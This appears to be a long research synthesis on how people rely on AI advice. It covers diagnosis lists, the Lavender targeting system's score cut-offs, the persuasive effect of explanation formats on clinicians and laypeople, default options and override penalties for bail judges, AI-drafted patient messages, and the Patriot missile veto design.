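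A ranked list from an AI had a clearer effect in a small study, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-two physicians read 16 written cases and had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses for each. Half of them also saw an AI's top ten diagnoses, which didn't include the right one in eight of the cases. In those eight cases, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list were on it, and so were wrong, about 15 percentage points more than among physicians who never saw it.

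Across all the cases, the list influenced the physicians' third diagnosis more than their first. The share that matched the list rose by 19 percentage points for third diagnoses and 10 for first ones. Physicians seem to have kept many of their own leading diagnoses and used the list to fill the remaining places, where they might otherwise have put an unusual diagnosis.

A longer list is more likely to include the right answer. One study in the review *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* found that a diagnostic program put the right diagnosis first in 28% of cases and somewhere in its top ten in 68%. But people use very long lists badly. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 faces led to more false matches and fewer correct ones than shorter lists. Reviewers also took longer and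 were less confident, and experience did not prevent these effects.

Another drawback of a fixed-length list is that it always produces candidates, even if none is plausible. All three faces in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment belonged to people who were presumably innocent. Participants could answer "none of them", but 74% picked someone.

### Lavender and the cut-off for becoming a target

The alternative to a fixed length is to list everyone above a certain score. The list can then be empty or contain thousands of names, and whoever sets the cut-off decides who is on it. These invented figures show what happens when a commander lowers the cut-off on a system that scores suspected militants:

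| Cut-off | People listed | Wrongly listed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 250 | 13% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 1,250 | 31% |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, but a person who scores 75 is absent from the first two lists and appears as a target on the third.

According to Fortune, Lavender, the Israeli system reportedly used in Gaza, gave almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 names at one point.

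Sources also said intelligence officers knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that means 90% of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. It can hardly mean that the system was right about 90% of everyone it scored. In a population of about two million, that would be some 200,000 errors, most of them civilians wrongly marked as militants, which is far more people than were on the list.

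The cut-off also determines how much checking is possible. One officer would need about 206 hours to review 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. A commander who lowers the cut-off without adding reviewers therefore puts more doubtful names on the list and leaves less time to examine each one.

Accounts of the actual review conflict. Yuval Abraham's original investigation in +972 magazine, *Lavender* (2024), reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people with little human oversight. In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source says that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, without having to examine the underlying intelligence. The sources were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

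Israel's military, the IDF, replied to the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes part of the reply, in which the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Washington Times (2024) quoted the IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently, and software only gives them information.

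The accounts disagree about both what Lavender produced and how long people spent checking it. If +972's sources are right, a high score nearly amounted to a decision to kill. If the IDF is right, nobody became a target without an analyst's own examination, and a score, if there was one, could at most have influenced whose file the analyst opened. If Kahn and colleagues are right that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted, the most important human judgement in the process was a commander's choice of cut-off, made before any officer looked at a name.

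An independent examination also needs independent information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. An analyst who checks a name against the same faulty data may simply confirm the error, even with plenty of time. Records of the scores, the cut-offs and the time spent on each name could settle much of the dispute. However, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

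## Explanations and their format

An explanation gives the decision-maker something to check besides the advice itself, and its format determines what they can check. For example, a system that classifies a mole in a photo as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, could support that answer in four common ways.

| Format | What the screen shows | What a person can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
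| Image highlight (heat map) | Colours over the areas that most affected the answer | Whether the model used the mole or something irrelevant, such as a pen mark on the skin | What the model found there |
| Similar past cases | Earlier melanomas that resemble this mole | Whether they really look alike | Harmless moles that look just as similar |
| Written reasons | "Irregular border, several colours" | Whether the mole has these features | Whether these features produced the answer |
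| Reasoning steps | The features, the alternatives, and why the model rejected each one | Each step, and whether the conclusion follows | Evidence the model overlooked |

A heat map that highlights the edge of a mole could mean that the model detected an irregular border, or that it misclassified a smooth one as irregular. Explanations that show similar cases can be one-sided. The system in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) retrieved only images with the same label as its prediction, so when it misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, people saw only melanomas to compare it with.

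Written reasons and reasoning steps are easier to read, but they can be good in one way and bad in another. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct explanations, whose factual claims are true, faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its answer, and plausible explanations, which people find convincing. A statement that the mole has an irregular border could be correct and plausible but unfaithful if the model had responded to the pen mark.

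An explanation may also expose some errors and hide others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studies software that judges how far a cancer has spread. One explanation format let radiologists verify individual lesions but not the logic that turned those lesions into a stage.

### Medical students and written reasons

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations of AI advice on 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 exam-style cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions, and divided 100 percentage points of probability among five possible drugs, one of which was right. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and could revise their numbers. Students earned more when they put more probability on the right drug.

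About half of the students saw GPT-4o's reasons as well as its advice. In each group, some saw a single recommendation, while others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as "70% B, 30% A". The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
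| Change in points | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised the overall average by about 3.3 points. If explanations still raised the average by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, they would help overall with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time, because 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44. But this counts a point lost to wrong advice the same as a point gained from right advice. If a lost point mattered more than about three and a half times as much as a gained one, explanations from this AI would do more harm than good.

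The effect was largest when either the student's first choice or the AI's advice was right, but not both:

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the middle two rows, explanations moved students towards the AI by about 14 points, whether the AI or the student was right. So the explanations seem to have made students side with the AI more often without helping them judge when they should. The average rose because the AI was better at these questions than the students, who had scored 61.7% on a similar test beforehand.

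### Do probabilities make it worse?

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities, but by only 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a doctor might be sceptical of "70%" alone, but that a convincing explanation of why the drug fits can make the doctor falsely certain.

The evidence for this is weak. The loss of 3.1 points was not statistically significant, but it also did not differ significantly from 6.6. The difference is 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, based on the reported standard errors.

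Students who saw probabilities also did better when the AI was wrong, with or without explanations:

| When the AI was wrong | Single recommendation | Two choices with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| With explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |

Students who saw the probabilistic format had more to lose from an explanation. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as giving the same information, but the probabilistic one also named a second drug, which could have been the right one. In their sample case, the AI rates atorvastatin at 70% and fenofibrate at 30%, and the explanation gives reasons for trying atorvastatin first. A simpler account of the larger loss is that such an explanation could lead students to dismiss a useful second suggestion.

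### How persuasive reasons inflate perceived accuracy

Khanna and colleagues explain their results by adding a term for persuasion to Bayes' rule. With two options, their model becomes

odds of the recommended option after the advice = odds before × μ / (1 − μ) × *e*^(λ*q*).

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, *q* is how good its explanation seems, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to *q*. One assumption is that a language model's reasons seem equally good, on average, whether its answer is right or wrong. If so, *q* carries no information about accuracy, and a rational reader would ignore it (λ = 0). A reader who is swayed by it acts as if the AI were more accurate than it is.

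Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of diagnosis A, and the only alternative is B. The AI recommends B. The odds of B were 3 to 7 before the advice. If the doctor treats the AI as 73% accurate, they become

3/7 × 0.73/0.27 = 1.16, or a probability of about 54%.

If a persuasive explanation leads the doctor to treat the AI as 88% accurate, they become

3/7 × 0.88/0.12 = 3.14, or about 76%.

At 54%, the doctor would probably want another test. At 76%, they might start treatment for B.

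The 88% comes from the experiment. Khanna and colleagues inferred from how far students changed their probabilities that the students treated explained advice as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Students who saw no explanation treated the advice as 83.9% and 75.8% accurate, respectively. Explanations therefore account for only about 4 of the 15 points by which 88.2% exceeds the AI's true accuracy. In the example, a doctor who treated unexplained advice as 83.9% accurate would already be 69% sure of B, and the explanation would add only 7 points.

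A figure above 73%, the AI's average accuracy, can be reasonable. A student who sees the right drug named may recognise why it is right, and should then move further than that average alone would justify. The 79.2% for wrong advice is clearer evidence of over-reliance, because a student who could spot errors would have treated that advice as less than 73% accurate.

Khanna and colleagues also report that explanations made students change their probabilities more after wrong advice than after right advice, and call this a failure of discernment. However, students often already agreed with the right advice, so they had less reason to change their probabilities. It is more worrying that explanations raised students' confidence when the AI was wrong, from 0.84 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.2 means no idea and 1 means certainty.

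The participants were students answering exam questions, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate to the whole world to argue for showing explanations selectively. They value explaining everything at $1.82 billion a year, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and a cost of $11,000 per error. Their arithmetic also appears to be wrong, because 3.3% of 500 million is 16.5 million errors, which would cost about $182 billion at $11,000 each.

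### Heat maps from a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model is using the wrong evidence. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians reviewed the cases and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps.

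The heat maps for two biased models indicated the flaw in each. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The other associated being overweight with heart failure, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its heat map highlighted body fat.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the AI changed that.

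| Change in accuracy, in points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heat maps may have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they did not recover all of it.

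To benefit from the map, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, work out that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "Risk raised because the patient is over 80" might have been easier to reject, but the experiment tested only image explanations.

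A heat map is even less useful when the model uses the right part of the image but misclassifies what it shows. Highlighting a patch of lung could then make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that radiologists and other physicians may rely too much on AI when it highlights a specific area of an X-ray.

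Heat maps also seem to add little to good advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not significant.

### Laypeople and moles

Xu and colleagues' dermatology study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared several formats. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar cases or reasons written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images.

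| Change in accuracy with AI, in points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Formats that made people follow right advice more often also made them follow wrong advice more often, and written reasons had the largest effect on both. The extra harm from written reasons compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

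Xu and colleagues think that written reasons are persuasive because they are easy to absorb. People have to interpret a heat map or compare similar cases themselves, whereas a paragraph gives them a ready-made interpretation. The words may also change what people see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and explained that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign, and a layperson who looks for it in a slightly uneven mole will probably find it.

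In this experiment, a separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for whatever answer that model had given. These reasons rarely mentioned features that weren't there, but they often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to see. Anyone asked to justify a diagnosis of melanoma can usually find something suspicious about a mole. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

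Most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people some worry and unnecessary appointments. But wrongly reassuring someone with melanoma is much worse than needlessly worrying someone with a harmless mole, so the overall improvement is a poor measure of whether written explanations help patients.

### Were the doctors really resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. This task was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised that rate by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the format.

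Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while someone with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the result supports it less than it appears to, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. The laypeople started at about 70% accuracy on a two-way choice, so wrong advice could cause a much larger measurable drop.

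The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about four-fifths of cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. Many seem to have put its answer second or third, since the right diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time. Someone who often doesn't put the AI's answer first will avoid some of its errors without having to recognise them.

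To separate expertise from difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that a larger share of them than of the physicians were "deferential". Participants counted as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. But given two cases with wrong AI advice, someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time would miss both about 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish low skill from deference, which also weakens the finding that the most deferential people had the lowest accuracy to begin with.

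Written reasons had one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were most accurate with the prediction alone. They were on average, but the 8-point difference from written reasons was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 21 points worse with written reasons to 4 points better.

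### When people can tell good reasons from bad ones

Of 13 medical studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found harm. Such disagreement would be expected if explanations simply increased reliance, as the results so far might suggest, because their average effect would then depend on how often the AI was right. But in some experiments, including the one in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, explanations also helped people catch errors.

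An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong if it more often survives checking when the advice is right. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the advice is right after checking = μ / (1 − μ) × (share of right advice that passes) / (share of wrong advice that passes).

The invented figures below describe two people using an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| Reader | Right advice that passes | Wrong advice that passes | Chance the AI is right if the explanation passes | Chance if it fails |
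|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot check the reasons | 90% | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| Can check the reasons | 90% | 40% | 86% | 31% |

A reader who can spot errors in an explanation should trust the AI more after finding none and reject its advice after finding one. A reader who can't spot them learns nothing from the explanation, however convincing it is. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study treated explained advice as 79% to 88% accurate, rather like readers who can spot errors and have found none. But they had difficulty spotting errors, which suggests that most were closer to readers who can't.

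Kayser and colleagues studied how the quality of an explanation relates to the quality of the advice. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge an AI's findings on 80 chest X-rays each. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both. Three radiologists separately rated how factually correct each explanation was, which gives four combinations:

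| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect explanation | Revealing | Confusing |
| Mostly correct explanation | Misleading | Convincing |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helped people notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but good explanations led people to agree with it. An explanation can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it may give the right location for a white patch on an X-ray, but the patch may be pneumonia instead of blood.

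Kayser and colleagues found that written reasons alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format, but they did not find that heat maps were especially good by themselves. Perhaps the map helped people check the text. For example, if the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right lung, the reader can see that something is wrong.

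### Checking the steps against evidence

The format's effect also depends on whether the reader can see the evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* followed its visual puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which answered the chosen questions correctly 60% of the time.

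| Support | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's reasons helped people follow more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. People who saw these reasons were the only group more accurate than the AI alone. On the visual puzzles, by contrast, adding an explanation to the AI's answer barely changed accuracy, but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

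A likely reason is that the text of a logic question contains everything needed to solve it. If the model's explanation bases a conclusion on the second sentence, the reader can check that sentence. Comparing a verbal description of a pattern with a grid of shapes is harder. But the AI models also differed between the two tasks, and each group in the LSAT experiment had only 20 people. Ease of checking also can't be the whole explanation, because an expert's reasons for the same kind of question helped much less. Even with the model's reasons, people failed to correct more than half of its errors.

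Experts have more to check an explanation against. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan and with what they know about the disease, whereas a layperson who reads "irregular border" may not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which good rationales encouraged readers to adopt correct advice but could also lead them to over-rely on wrong advice. The researchers, led by Jiyoung Song, suggest that expertise may be a safeguard.

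Explanations do not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. *Proto-Caps* describes a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with an AI that rated features of each nodule and showed typical examples. These explanations improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right and tended to reduce it when the AI was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why they were persuasive. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations also reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, most of all among the quarter of students with the best first answers. Their probability of giving the right drug fell from 25.5% without explanations to 15.5% with them. For the weakest quarter, whose probability was already low, it fell from 9.2% to 6.6%.

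How the system produces its reasons probably also matters. If a model works through the evidence before it answers, a mistake may leave a visible gap or contradiction in the steps. This may partly explain why step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists. If another model writes the reasons afterwards, as in the dermatology study, it can make a wrong answer sound sensible but cannot correct it. No experiment here compares the two methods using the same answers and the same readers.

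In military targeting, an officer can check the AI's reason for a recommendation only if they can open the evidence it refers to, such as drone footage or an intercepted call.

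## Default options and the timing of advice

An explanation helps only someone who checks it. A display can discourage checking by setting a default, an option that takes effect unless the decision-maker changes it. It can also do so by showing the advice before the decision-maker has thought about the case. An AI-drafted reply to a patient, for example, does both.

### Four kinds of default

The four arrangements below differ in what happens when the person does nothing, and in what happens when they click without thinking.

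| Arrangement | Example | Person does nothing | Person clicks without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | An antibiotic ticked on an order form | No order goes out | The patient gets the antibiotic |
| Pre-filled draft | An AI-written reply to a patient | No reply goes out | The patient gets the AI's reply |
| Approval before action | A recommended strike | No strike | The strike goes ahead |
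| Action unless vetoed | A missile launch with a ten-second countdown | The missile launches | The operator may stop a sound launch |

Only the veto arrangement lets the system act while the operator is overloaded or looking at another screen. The other three require a click, but clicking takes very little thought. If an officer approves every recommendation, the strikes are the same as they would be with no officer, as the anonymous sources alleged about Lavender.

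### Effort, endorsement and blame

Changing a default takes effort, so leaving an AI draft alone is easier than editing it. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians say AI drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, because small edits are easier than writing from scratch.

A default can also look like an endorsement. A doctor who finds the antibiotic already ticked may assume that the hospital ticked it because most such patients need it. If that is true, the doctor has learned something useful from the default.

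The third reason is blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who went against a system's advice will have to explain the decision, while one who followed it can point to the advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, while the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

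Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little.

### Following advice that is probably wrong

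McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge can detain a defendant, which is the safe option, or release them. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble leads to a loss of *F*, and releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear leads to a loss of *M*. As with the crisis line, the judge should detain when the probability of trouble is above *F* / (*F* + *M*).

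McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty, *K*, which the judge pays only after releasing someone against the system's advice and turning out to be wrong. When the system recommends detention, the judge's cut-off falls to

*F* / (*F* + *M* + *K*).

Suppose *F* and *M* are both 1 and *K* is 3. The cut-off falls from 50% to 20%. Now take a judge who has considered the system's advice and everything else, and puts the probability of trouble at 30%. The judge is therefore 70% sure that the advice to detain is wrong. The expected costs are

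release: 0.3 × (1 + 3) = 1.2

detain: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

The judge detains, so the public bears an expected loss of 0.7. Releasing would have carried an expected loss of only 0.3, not counting the penalty. The judge hasn't misunderstood the advice or trusted it too much, and better explanations or confidence figures wouldn't necessarily help.

Effort differs slightly from blame because every override requires it, including correct ones. If each override takes effort *k*, the cut-off becomes (*F* − *k*) / (*F* + *M*), so an effort of 0.6 would also lower it to 20%. The expected blame shrinks as the judge becomes surer that the advice is wrong, but the effort stays the same. If an error is minor enough that *F* is less than *k*, nobody will correct it, even if they are certain the advice is wrong.

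Advice can still reduce errors. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm are each given a random number between 0 and 1, and releasing the defendant is a mistake if the numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge alone decides wrongly 25% of the time. Advice cuts that to 12.5%, and a penalty of 3 on overriding advice to detain raises it to about 14.8%. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some other settings any recommendation is worse than none.

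Some researchers suggest that a system should recommend the safe option less often if people are afraid to override it, and should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) tested a related idea in a hiring game. People who got recommendations designed to complement what they already knew did better than both the algorithm alone and people who got its best prediction.

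The model assumes that people use their own information well, but many may not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Discouraging overrides does harm only to the extent that it stops good ones, so a penalty for overriding would probably have improved decisions by most of those judges.

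### Drafts that doctors leave unchanged

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. The only errors in the drafts were the model's own. A surgeon corrected one draft's claim that no needle goes into the eye during the operation.

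The surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 editable drafts. One surgeon left in advice to wait a week before hair washing, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". The effort model predicts this for small errors.

Surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds with an editable draft. But when they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged, which must have averaged about 21 seconds. That is enough time to read about 60 words. A hospital that required surgeons to edit more drafts would lose much of the time saved.

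Even so, the drafts improved the answers. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited and unedited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with 7 of those written from editable drafts. Without a draft, the surgeons writing the answers had typed only about 90 characters for each, and a short reply can easily omit a warning.

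AI drafts can also change what doctors recommend. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) had six oncologists write their own answers to 26 invented messages from cancer patients, then edit GPT-4's drafts for 26 others. Replies averaged 34 words without AI and 160 with it, close to the drafts' 169. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts. Both contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' unaided replies, and were less likely to include what the doctor would do next.

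In 12 of 156 ratings, the oncologists thought a draft could cause severe harm or death if they sent it unedited. They edited the more harmful drafts more heavily, but they seem to have missed what the drafts left out. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewers can be very good at catching visible errors.

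More recent drafts have errors too. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an automated checker on 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. The checker flagged at least one error in about a fifth of them. In a sample of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in more drafts than the checker did.

Clinicians in real hospitals are less passive than the eye surgeons. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians used drafts in pilots, that nearly all drafts needed edits, and that time savings were inconsistent. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital could start each reply from the draft or from a blank page. They chose the draft for 529 of 919 messages and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227. Having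 to choose may have made them less passive, because a draft that appears only on request isn't a default. Writing to real patients under their own names may have had the same effect.

### Patriot and the ten-second veto

The best-known failures of the veto arrangement are the Patriot system's 2003 shootdowns of a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, which involved no modern AI. The system's computers identified incoming objects and displayed the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* reports that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training for such a system.

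The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, conducted the official review. The full report is classified, but SpaceNews reported the main points of a summary. The panel found that Patriot had too much autonomy, which likely played a role in the shootdowns, and that its crews should have had a greater part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It still judged the system a "substantial success".

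Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that identified another cause. For 12 years, the Army had trained Patriot officers to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. Because there were so many causes, the inquiries cannot show that an approval rule alone would have saved the aircraft.

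A veto is sometimes the right choice. In the invented figures below, an operator faces 100 alerts and has time to check only 40. The operator judges those 40 correctly, and the default applies to the other 60.

| Mix of alerts | Rule | Friendly aircraft fired on | Enemy missiles let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles, 10 aircraft | Fire unless vetoed | 6 | 0 |
| | Fire only if approved | 0 | 54 |
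| 10 missiles, 90 aircraft | Fire unless vetoed | 54 | 0 |
| | Fire only if approved | 0 | 6 |

Time pressure causes errors whether a system acts unless the operator vetoes it or waits for the operator's approval, but the default determines which kind of error is likely. A veto rule suits a heavy missile attack, which the Patriot crews had trained for, but is disastrous when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly.

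Simulations from the same period showed a similar trade-off. In one, a single operator supervised four armed drones that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. A system that acted unless the operator vetoed it performed best on several measures, but operators with this kind of support showed signs of automation bias. In a simulation of Tomahawk missile planning, people used the automation more often under time pressure, when they have the least time to check it.

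### AI first or AI second

Advice can pre-empt someone's judgement even if they have to enter every decision themselves. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its views with the physician's and criticise both. Physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored it on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

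| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both AI groups did significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two AI groups was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

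The 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, because no separate group worked without AI. Some of that group's improvement could therefore come from looking at the case a second time. After the AI's advice, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the AI-second cases but fell in 12.

Other studies give more reason to worry about early advice. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products such as a camera and a dog leash after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Product ratings carry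 much lower stakes than medical decisions and have no right answer, but the experiment isolates the effect of order.

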